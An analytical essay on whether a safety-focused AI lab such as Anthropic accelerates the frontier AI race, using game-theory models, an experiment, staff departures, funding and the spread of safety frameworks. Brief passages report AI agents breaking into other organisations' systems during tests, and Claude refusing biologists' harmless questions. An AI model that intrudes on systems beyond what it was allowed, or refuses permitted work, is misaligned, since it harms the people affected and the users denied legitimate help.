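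Each player chooses x, how far to loosen its restrictions. Looser restrictions make its technology stronger, and player i wins the contest with probability x_i^α divided by the sum of x^α over all the players, where a higher α means that strength counts for more. A player who is stricter than another lowers its own chance of winning without making the world any safer, so it does better to loosen its restrictions until it matches the loosest player. In every equilibrium where players don't randomise, they all choose the same level. The levels they can sustain depend only on the player who most wants to win, because that player is the first to be tempted to loosen its restrictions further.

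A lab founded by people who care less about winning therefore makes no special difference here. It ends up copying its most reckless rival. It can still reduce the danger slightly by being one more competitor, which is the opposite of what most racing models predict. For a level of restrictions to hold, Polborn requires the *survival elasticity*, the percentage fall in the chance of survival when restrictions loosen by one percent, to be at least

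α × π(N − 1) / [N(N + π)]

where π is the value of winning to the most eager player, measured against a loss of 1 in a catastrophe. With α at 1 and π at 0.5, this comes to 0.100 for two players, 0.095 for three and 0.083 for four. In a bigger crowd, a slight loosening is less likely to change who wins, so more restraint is possible. Two players are the worst case whenever winning is worth less than a catastrophe costs (π below 1). If π is above 1, three players are worse than two.

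Everyone being completely reckless is also always an equilibrium, because no one can lower the risk alone. But Polborn notes that only the safest equilibrium survives if the players move one after another. A careful lab might therefore help by moving first and showing the others where to stop, though this can lower the risk only to the level that the most eager player would accept anyway.

Real risks probably fall between Gan's assumption and Polborn's. If several labs train similar systems by similar methods, a flaw in one is likely to exist in all, and it will appear first in the most advanced or least restricted system. Model theft or staff error looks more like a separate risk at each company, so one company's care does reduce the overall risk.

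### When the leader slows down

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger also depends on a single lab, the one with the most capable system. Whether one firm's restraint works depends on how the other will respond, and they show exactly when restraint is worthwhile.

Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. Finally, let the *effective hazard* be the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing worth exactly what it is worth under the true, changing risk. The cutoffs that separate low, intermediate and high danger are then

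(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

If both firms slow to the pace of safety, each gives up growth from its own progress but avoids the damage from its rival's. The first expression is the net loss. If only one firm slows, it still suffers the damage from its rival's progress, and the second expression is its loss. Between the two cutoffs, a firm gains by slowing only if its rival slows too. Above the second cutoff, the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

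In their example of the middle case, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. One firm has a small lead and is exactly at the limit of what is safe. It could slow to the pace of safety while its rival races to catch up. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe permanently, but if the rival races on, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Its payoff is 0.3396, against 0.3448 had it raced from the start, so it races for a gain of only 1.5 percent.

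In the equilibrium where the firms pace themselves, the firm that is behind always develops at full speed until it catches up. This adds no danger, because the risk depends only on the leader. It would be counterproductive for the follower to slow down, because the leader would have to wait longer and would have less reason to stop.

This is the best argument in any of these models for a breakaway lab to stay close to the frontier. A careful lab that trails can't reduce the risk by slowing down, but if it catches up, the leader can lose less by waiting, and if it takes the lead, it can stop. This works only if the leader expects the newcomer to slow down once it catches up, and a leader already too far ahead of safety will keep racing whatever the newcomer does. The follower's AI models must also be harmless while it catches up, which is harder to believe of a lab only a few months behind.

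The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits. The economists point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society, but they don't work out what happens when only one of the two firms does.

### The saviour's trap

Concern for society could also make a lab hurry. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the economist David Tan describes a "savior's trap", in which a lab that thinks it is safer than its rivals sees that as a reason to deploy first.

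His model compares deploying AGI now with letting a rival deploy it. Let V be the value of a working system, I the cost of deployment, and D the damage that a catastrophe would do to each lab. The lab believes that its own system would be safe with probability p and its rival's with probability q. If the winner takes everything, the lab's gain from going first is

pV − I + D(p − q)

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is zero if the lab thinks the two systems are equally safe. The size of the catastrophe then doesn't affect the decision, because the lab suffers it whichever system causes it, and the lab goes first if V exceeds I/p. If the lab thinks its own system is safer, the threshold falls to [I − D(p − q)]/p.

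When I is 10, D is 50 and p is 0.6, a lab that thinks its rival is just as safe will deploy once V reaches 16.7. If it rates its rival's safety at 0.5, it will deploy at 8.3, even though deployment is worth the risk in its own right only when V is at least 50. With the rival still at 0.5, doubling D to 100 lowers the threshold to zero. So a lab that trusts itself more than its rival deploys sooner the more it fears catastrophe.

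Tan gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI as examples of labs whose leaders have justified moving fast by saying they are more careful than their rivals. They can't all be the safest, but one of them might be, and that lab's reasoning would be correct. If a rival is about to release a more dangerous system, releasing a safer one first reduces the risk. But this reasoning ignores the possibility that both labs wait. In Tan's model, as in practice, more time for safety research makes every system safer. If two labs each release early to get ahead of the other, they lose that time, and both can end up releasing a more dangerous system than either would have released later.

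Zarkesh describes a very similar altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead. He joined the company in October 2024 to work on training AI to use computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He grew disturbed by how much it seemed to take before the company would risk falling behind. His examples of safety policies that gave way include a recent reversal over "zero data retention" for business customers.

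Tan mostly takes the gap between p and q as given, though he suggests it could arise honestly if labs invest different amounts in safety. Zarkesh's point that labs have a motive to distrust their rivals suggests a less flattering explanation. He adds that employees have a similar motive, because they find it very uncomfortable to think their work may be doing harm. He noticed this in himself as other companies came to share many of Anthropic's concerns, and says he did not see how motivated his reasoning was until he had left. If he is right, the saviour premium will tend to persist even when rivals improve.

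Zarkesh's letter nevertheless credits Anthropic with setting precedents for its rivals, doing valuable research on alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend), and making an enormous effort to raise awareness of the risks. He also lists recent sacrifices that it made alone: bringing in external evaluators, delaying its next big training run, and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

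These concessions are the best reply to Zarkesh. Only a lab at the frontier can delay a frontier training run, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model only the leader's restraint lowers the risk. Zarkesh himself accepts that a strong competitive position is valuable because it brings influence over the industry. The concessions also suggest that Anthropic will sometimes accept the danger of falling behind. This is a good defence of keeping Anthropic near the front now that it exists, but a weaker defence of having founded it, since a lab that first added to the race may only be undoing its own contribution when it slows down. Zarkesh seems to hold both views. He doubts that Anthropic has made the world better so far, but thinks it is now in an extraordinary position to do so if it can stop relying on a low opinion of everyone else.

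### How people behave in a simplified race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some evidence of how people respond to a careful or careless rival, which none of these models shows. The evidence comes from an online game in which pairs of participants acted as competing technology companies.

In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Two safe players earned 1 each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player in front won a prize of 100 but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe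 development, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players took the unsafe option about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice of gambles, did not predict what they did. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, so the findings that follow are exploratory.

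The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high. This is mildly good news for a careful lab, because safe play tended to meet with safe play. Part of the pattern may simply reflect that some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. In a second analysis that allowed for such differences, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds by only about a third for a player who had just played safe, and this result fell just short of statistical significance.

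The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 percent. This result was barely statistically significant, and only in the analysis that accounted for the player's opening move. But among players who had just been unsafe, those further ahead were somewhat more likely to be unsafe again. A careful lab that overtakes a careful rival might therefore tempt the rival to cut corners, but these data don't show that players who fall behind generally become reckless.

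The human players also competed only in pairs, so the experiment can't show what a third company does. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play the same game, and then a version for three to five players. They found that the effect of adding competitors differed from model to model. The models are also poor substitutes for executives, because some could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated their expected payoffs, and changing the required answer format could change their choices.

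The game also differed from the real race in that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks. A careless rival could beat the other players but couldn't endanger them, so they had no reason to slow down for each other's sake, or to hurry in order to protect everyone from a careless winner.

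## How a new lab can speed up its rivals

A breakaway lab speeds up the industry if it brings in people, money or computing power that would not otherwise have gone into building AI. It can also give rivals a reason to train or release a model sooner than they had planned. Zarkesh's charge that Anthropic accelerated the race is mostly about this second effect. Much of the evidence shows only what happened after Anthropic's decisions, so it takes some care to work out what those decisions caused.

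### People and what they know

Anthropic's first fourteen people came from OpenAI, so its founding did not at first add researchers to the industry. But Anthropic grew from about 50 people in the summer of 2022 to around 500 within two years, according to Perrigo, and some of them probably would not otherwise have worked at another frontier lab.

The people a safety-focused lab is most likely to add to the industry are those who joined because they were worried about AI. In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) describes how the labs draw people from the AI safety community. The chief executive of Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder of safety work, left for Anthropic, and Douglas has heard of people applying for safety fellowships mainly as a fast route into a lab. Some of this is hearsay, and a recruit who does only safety research may do little to speed up AI development.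 But a company without a reputation for caution would have struggled to hire these people.

Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them. In Anthropic's case, the general recipe was already public, since several of its future founders had published the scaling laws in January 2020, but very few people had practical experience of training at large scale. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand Nvidia chips at once, at a time when doctoral students at leading universities considered ten a luxury. After the split, the people with that experience were divided between OpenAI and Anthropic.

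Knowledge can reach a rival without anybody founding a company. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo there on the benefits of making language models larger. By Hao's account, GPT-3 convinced DeepMind to put more resources into the idea the following year, so a working model seems to have been more persuasive than the memo.

Anthropic now guards its methods closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks, saw confidential evidence, but Anthropic cut most of what METR had found most informative from the published version to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that its knowledge would speed up its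 rivals. Secrecy slows the spread of that knowledge, but employees can still leave with what they remember. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how fast Anthropic itself is moving.

### Money and chips

Anthropic's earliest funding was probably the least likely to have gone to another lab instead. Perrigo lists Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn among the first investors. Both are technology billionaires with ties to effective altruism, a movement that took catastrophic risks from AI seriously before most people did. Without a safety-minded company to back, they might well have spent the money on research or on something unrelated to AI. Sam Bankman-Fried, another self-described effective altruist who was later imprisoned for fraud, invested $500 million through his cryptocurrency firm.

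It is harder to tell how much later investors added to total spending on AI. By 2024 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion, with Amazon and Google among the backers. Both companies were training their own models, so they were funding a competitor as well as their in-house teams. Some of that money may have come out of the in-house budgets, but it is unlikely that all of it did.

The sums have since become much larger. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and on course for $50 billion by the end of June 2026, according to 龙's article *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. If nine-tenths of the $81 billion from Anthropic's share offering in November would otherwise have gone to other AI companies, the remaining $8 billion would still be about forty times the roughly $200 million that Canada and Germany committed to Bengio's LawZero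 in October. A lab can therefore add billions of dollars to the industry even if most of its funding would have gone to other AI companies anyway, though nobody has measured the real fraction, and $8 billion might make little difference to an industry of this size.

Customers' payments raise the same difficulty. Some of Anthropic's customers would otherwise have bought from OpenAI or Google, and their money would have funded a rival's research. The customers who enlarged the market were those who bought because no other model did what they wanted as well as Claude did.

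A new lab's demand for chips slows its rivals in the short term but can speed them up over several years. Chipmakers can't expand quickly, so in any given year a lab that buys more chips leaves fewer for its rivals or makes them pay more. But the extra demand also gives manufacturers a reason to build more factories, and every lab can eventually buy the chips those factories make. Labs spend enough on training for these effects to matter. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3, released in March 2024, cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. He expected frontier models that year to cost about $1 billion, and the trend pointed to about $10 billion for the generation after.

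As long as Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has nothing to sell, it can't take rivals' customers or outdo their products. It can still bid for researchers and chips, and its investors may be increasing the total invested in AI. LawZero hires from the same small group of specialists, but it intends to build a system without goals of its own, so a researcher who moves there from a frontier lab probably slows the race slightly.

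### Whether careful people should join

The dispute over resources extended to individual staff in the autumn of 2026, when several people told safety-minded employees to leave the frontier labs. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had started at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic earlier that year because he considered it more cautious, The Straits Times reported.

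*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces Coxon's resignation post. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI did not grasp the stakes. People at Anthropic did, but they were sure that nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt obliged to get there first. He thought that trying to solve safety at top speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". He believed there were better ones, because recent attacks by AI agents had made it more realistic for American labs to agree to pace their work.

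Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so his leaving fairly clearly did not speed anything up. The effect of leaving is harder to judge for people who work on safety. In his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), Yoshua Bengio asks them to leave too. He grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public to do some good with. But he argues that their safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects each company's claim that it must build the technology first because only it would use it morally, and he thinks none of them is ready to build it safely.

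Two senior people at Anthropic agreed with much of what Coxon said but stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everybody within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Nolan (2026) reports both statements in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Marks's statement is useful evidence of why companies keep building, because he can see how such decisions are made, although he does not name the competitors.

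The usual reason for staying at a lab is that somebody worse would take the job. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes former colleagues who feel caught between making way for less conscientious people and taking part in enormous harm. Their fear of being replaced by somebody worse is reasonable for a single post, but less so for the industry as a whole. If experienced pretraining researchers are scarce, whoever fills Coxon's place has probably left a similar one at another lab, and eventually a post stays empty or goes to somebody less skilled. A safety researcher's departure may do less to slow development, which can continue at the same speed without safety staff. Benton will keep working on the problem at METR, where he will assess the companies from outside.

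The blogger Scott Alexander argued against telling people to quit, in an essay that Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. SURA is Alexander's name for the view that companies and employees should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" even if everybody else carries on. He would prefer a worldwide pause but doubts that it will happen. Without one, he thinks much of the remaining hope lies with companies whose staff take the danger seriously, so there would be less hope if those people left.

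Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes the fallback in *Contra Scott on SURA*. The careful companies race to widen their lead, stop just before AI becomes truly dangerous, spend the lead on making their system safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. Buterin considers this functionally the same as an openly nationalistic race, because anyone who believes in their own good intentions can adopt it. He prefers Alexander's older principle of acting in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same. Alexander replied, in a passage quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, that his first choice is an agreement that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most careful companies, which he accepts they might fail to arrange.

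A good deal depends on whether racing uses up time that safety research needs. Mowshowitz argues that it does, while Alexander lists this among the doubtful assumptions behind SURA. A little arithmetic shows what each side has to believe. Suppose that racing by the careful labs brings dangerous AI forward by *a* months for everybody and leaves those labs a lead of *L* months. They lose *a* months of ordinary safety research, and they turn *L* other months into research on nearly finished systems. If one such month is worth *m* ordinary ones, racing gains useful research only when

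m > 1 + a/L

If racing loses two months and gains a three-month lead, work on the advanced systems has to be at least 1.67 times as valuable as ordinary work. If it gains only one month, that work has to be at least three times as valuable. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will end up with a usable lead of less than a month. Work on the advanced systems could still be valuable enough, as Anthropic's founding argument about the need for frontier models implies, but a short lead makes the plan much harder to defend.

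Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees with Alexander about the value of a lead. He argues that monitoring and delay are expensive, and that a company can afford them only if it is ahead and has some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

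Geoffrey Irving, who carried the memo to DeepMind in 2019, replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a lab can limit this loss. He proposes that a frontier lab stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. The lab would risk losing only the months it spent waiting. He concedes that the lab would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others were following, and that companies rarely act on such evidence.

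The sequence of events that week in September is better evidence than usual that quitting raises awareness, but it doesn't show that anybody slowed down. Benton had planned to write about his departure at some point, and he says Coxon's resignation made him want to say more immediately. Hubinger and Marks were replying directly to Coxon.

### Claude and ChatGPT in 2022

Amodei decided to keep the first Claude for safety research about three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. That timing doesn't show that Anthropic hastened the launch, because it would be the same if OpenAI had never heard of Claude. Establishing a link would require evidence that OpenAI's managers knew about Claude and launched ChatGPT sooner because of it. This is possible, because rumours of an unreleased product can reach a competitor and alarm it as much as a launch could.

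Holding Claude back postponed the boom by at most about three months, and only if Claude would have caused the same frenzy as ChatGPT. If a start-up with 50 people would have attracted less attention, the delay was shorter, or there was none. Perrigo reckons that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told him that he suspected it was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

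The effect of ChatGPT on OpenAI's rivals is much better documented, because Hao reports what happened inside the companies. After GPT-3 came out in 2020, Jeff Dean, then head of research at Google, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not act on the suggestion until ChatGPT's release prompted them to declare a "code red", merge DeepMind with Google's other main AI group and set the combined team to build what became Gemini. Hao describes similar changes of mind at Meta and among Chinese investors.

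OpenAI is the clearest case of a breakaway lab speeding up its rivals. One of those rivals was DeepMind, the company OpenAI's founders had wanted to counterbalance.

### From Claude 3 to the present

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Both companies later released stronger models. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon were all training models by then, and further releases would have followed in any case.

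Evidence that one release prompted another would have to resemble Hao's account of Google, in which managers changed an existing plan when the rival product appeared. Without a report of such a change, the time between the two releases is a weaker clue. Training a frontier model takes months, so a company that responds to a competitor within a few weeks must have begun training before it saw the competitor's product. It can have changed only its release date, its price or the amount of testing. Such a response can still do harm, since it may cut testing short, but it doesn't show that the underlying research went any faster. A longer gap leaves time for a real change of plan, but also for many other causes to affect the release.

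The summer of 2026 shows how two labs can act alike without either following the other. AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated, OpenAI for two weeks in August. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model that it called significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares, and Nolan cites reports that Anthropic could be valued at almost $2 trillion and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion. Each company therefore had its own reasons to pause after the hacks and to resume training before the share sales, and might have behaved the same way if the other had not existed.

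### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic held back a release again in 2026, this time with far more to lose. It had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Before June, Anthropic gave access only to a few partner organisations that were using the models to strengthen computer security. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei gave these dates in October in reply to a critic, and said the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

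He had an obvious interest in presenting the decision as costly. But the dates still set a rough upper limit on how long the delay could have affected anyone else. According to Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws by October. That was eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos and about four months after everyone else could use it.

The delay's effect on the race depends on how GLM's developers caught up. They may have learned from Mythos's answers to users, as Zarkesh believes Chinese developers have done with Anthropic's models. If so, holding Mythos back until June slowed them too. If they were developing the same abilities independently, the delay didn't change the pace of their research and only used up Anthropic's lead. Knowing when they began training, and on what data, would make it possible to tell which happened.

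Rivals could also learn from Mythos without using it. In early tests, the restricted version reportedly found more than ten thousand serious flaws in some of the world's most important software and could work for over 16 hours without a break. Any lab that read those results knew that such a system was possible and roughly what it would be worth. Some critics dismissed the restricted release as marketing that showed off the model's power while denying people access. They may be wrong about the motive, but a company that withholds a product while advertising its abilities still has some influence on competitors.

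The delay also did not stop Anthropic's staff from using the model. In a survey the company described on 4 June, staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive as they would have been without AI tools. People tend to overrate their own output, so the real gain may have been much smaller. But Anthropic's research continued while the public waited for Mythos, and the delay may even have widened the gap between what the company could do and what outsiders could see. In Gan's model, where the danger comes from the pace of research, such a delay would matter little. The delay did give the people defending computer systems four months to repair them before attackers could use the same tool.

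Even a warning about AI can spur competitors. In the 4 June essay that described the survey, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. An analyst posting as Serenity took this to mean that Anthropic wanted everyone else to stop while it led, and predicted that such statements would encourage every country to invest in AI. This is one person's guess, but it is plausible, because governments that hear a leading company describe its product as immensely powerful may conclude that they need one too.

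### Did progress speed up?

If Anthropic sped up the whole industry, the effect might be visible in the pace of progress after the company reached the frontier. Its own pace has clearly increased. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that the company is developing AI twice as fast as in the previous year. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted as of May 2026, and that its engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The amount of code is a poor measure of discovery, though, and METR reports that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret much of the confidential evidence.

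These figures describe one company. The natural way to measure the whole industry would be an index that combines many tests of AI capability into a single score and tracks the best model over time. Suppose that such an index rose faster after March 2024, when Claude 3 took the lead by some measures. The investment that followed ChatGPT would have reached the training of new models at about the same time, and AI had also begun to do some of the work of AI research. Without a comparable industry that lacked Anthropic, the index could not separate Anthropic's effect from these other causes. The starting date is also debatable, since a new lab may begin to worry its rivals before its models are the best, or long afterwards.

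In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that money drives AI progress in the short run, and that progress no longer looks exponential after controlling for the amount invested. The evidence is a chart that somebody else posted online, so it needs checking. But even perfect evidence for this claim would not show that Anthropic didn't speed up its rivals. If Anthropic's presence frightened Google into spending more, the extra spending would be part of Anthropic's effect, and a comparison that held spending constant would hide it.

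A rougher method, which gives at least part of the answer, is to measure Anthropic's lead when it has the best model. Amodei put this lead at several months in early 2026. If he is right, removing Anthropic while leaving its rivals' work unchanged would set the frontier back by those months. When another lab is ahead, the same calculation gives zero. This method leaves out how the rivals would have behaved without Anthropic. They might have been slower without the pressure, or faster with its researchers and customers.

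### Whether the others would have raced anyway

Anthropic's defenders can reply that its rivals would have pursued advanced AI without it. DeepMind and OpenAI were doing so years before Anthropic existed, ChatGPT started the boom before Anthropic had released Claude, and Chinese developers had their own reasons for wanting models like Mythos. In February 2026, Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its pledge to pause. It argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe.

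Hao's reporting gives reasons to doubt that the race was inevitable. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for the technology without explaining exactly what it would be good for. She came to think the same was true of Silicon Valley, where other companies and investors were still hesitating in 2021 and did not spend on that scale until ChatGPT had shown what the money could buy. In her view, spending so much before then took OpenAI's unusual combination of wealthy founders, ideology and Altman's talent for raising money.

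This weakens the defence of OpenAI more than the defence of Anthropic, but the two companies' histories overlap. According to Hao, Amodei argued after GPT-2 that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them. OpenAI would gain a lead and use it to make the models safe, which is close to the fallback that Alexander defends. Instead, OpenAI opened GPT-3 to paying developers in June 2020, and companies across the industry took more interest in large language models. The people who most wanted to use the lead for safety had helped to create it, but OpenAI decided what to do with it. Those people left within months and founded Anthropic, where they would have more control over such decisions.

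By March 2023, when Anthropic had begun to offer Claude to customers, Google had declared its emergency and money was pouring into the field. The race would very likely have continued even if Anthropic had closed that month. This strongly supports the reply that there would have been a race anyway, but it doesn't settle how fast the race would have gone. The lead that Amodei says Anthropic partly gave up over Mythos was a matter of months, and a company that can build such a lead can plausibly make powerful AI arrive sooner by about as much.

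## How safety practices spread from one lab to another

Anthropic answers the charge that it speeds up the race mainly by arguing that it also makes its rivals more careful. A rival might copy a safety practice because it works, or because lacking it has begun to look bad. It might also hire people who used the practice at another lab. Customers and recruits might choose the more careful lab. Labs publish safety research that any competitor can use for free. Regulators sometimes turn a voluntary standard into law, which then applies to companies that would never have adopted it on their own.

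Borrowed research is hard to trace because a lab that uses a published technique doesn't have to say where it came from. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's newest monitoring system, which begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity. Several labs and universities developed the research behind such detectors, so it can't be credited to any single competitor.

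Staff moves are easier to see, but the best-known ones took cautious people away from OpenAI. Anthropic's founders, and later Jacob Coxon, left it for a lab they thought more careful. For good practices to reach other labs, people have to move the other way, out of the careful lab, or its rivals have to fear losing staff to it.

Customers can also reward a lab for being less careful. Constantin reports that, according to Amodei, Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse are so strict that they have become a joke among biologists, and competitors sometimes use this to win customers. When Claude refuses a biologist's harmless question, the biologist has a reason to switch to a competitor, but the people the safeguard protects have no say in that choice.

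### The spread of safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are the best test case because companies publish them with dates. Anthropic released the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. It committed the company to pause if a model was about to reach a new level of dangerous capability before the safeguards for that level were ready. Anthropic believes risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", so it evidently hoped others would copy the policy.

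OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

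| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies whose frameworks lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | None |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights from theft | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
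| A schedule for testing | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

All twelve share three elements, but this is weak evidence of copying because almost any corporate policy on a hazardous product would include them. The distinctive part of the RSP was the link between a threshold and a halt. Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Meta and Microsoft were not founded to make AI safe, so the idea clearly spread beyond the labs that were already concerned about safety.

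The dangers that the frameworks cover also suggest a common source. Amazon, Microsoft and the coding start-up Magic all list the automation of AI research as a risk, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. Amazon probably would not have put this beside biological weapons and cyberattacks on its own. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, seems to have written its list much more independently, since it includes discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

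Anthropic may not have been the common source, though. METR says that it introduced the concept of such frameworks in 2023, and that a company first piloted it that September. METR still offers to help labs that are considering a framework, and its *Published company policies* links to example drafts. In May 2023, researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off, wrote together about testing models for extreme risks. Some of the resemblance between frameworks may come from people talking to one another before any company had published one.

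Government pressure explains much of the later spread. In July 2023, two months before the first RSP, seven companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promised the White House that they would test models before release and protect the weights. The nine frameworks after Google DeepMind's all followed the Seoul summit, and several came out in February 2025, the month of the deadline set there. Under the Seoul text, companies would also set risk thresholds and promise not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. This is the RSP's main idea, so a company could have adopted it from the Seoul text without reading the RSP.

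Parallel invention is the least convincing explanation for the group as a whole, though it may account for part of what OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote, since both already had people working on dangerous capabilities. The other explanations fit together quite well. METR supplied an idea, Anthropic gave it a working example, and governments could then ask other companies for something that already existed. Without Anthropic, METR would have had to find another company to go first, and OpenAI might have agreed. Anthropic therefore probably led companies to adopt the practice sooner and influenced its form, but it is harder to argue that no frameworks would exist without it.

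Lawmakers have since taken over much of the design of safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice asks for risk tiers defined by what a model can do. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit both. Anthropic had already produced a separate compliance framework. The laws both companies faced are enough to explain OpenAI's document, though OpenAI might have copied this from Anthropic too.

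### Keeping the Seoul promise

A company can copy a framework without keeping to it. Publication is the simplest thing to check, and twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a frontier AI safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

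Sixty percent of the twenty signatories therefore kept a promise that required little more than staff time. The rate falls to 30 percent for the harder part of the promise, which was to set conditions for halting. According to METR's comparison, only six signatories had published conditions for halting both development and deployment, the same six that had all nine elements. Halting is also the part of a framework that could hurt a company's business most, so it is no surprise that fewer companies copied it.

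### What Anthropic changed in 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the RSP, which dropped the commitment to pause. The best account of the change is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let less careful rivals dominate. It also said that it would lose its ability to do safety research if it fell behind.

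Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave the company an incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

The new policy lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list is modest and includes keeping the protections already in place against chemical and biological misuse. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model has moved to the second list, as a recommendation. Anthropic also dropped its promise that once a model could do the work of one of its entry-level researchers, the company would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

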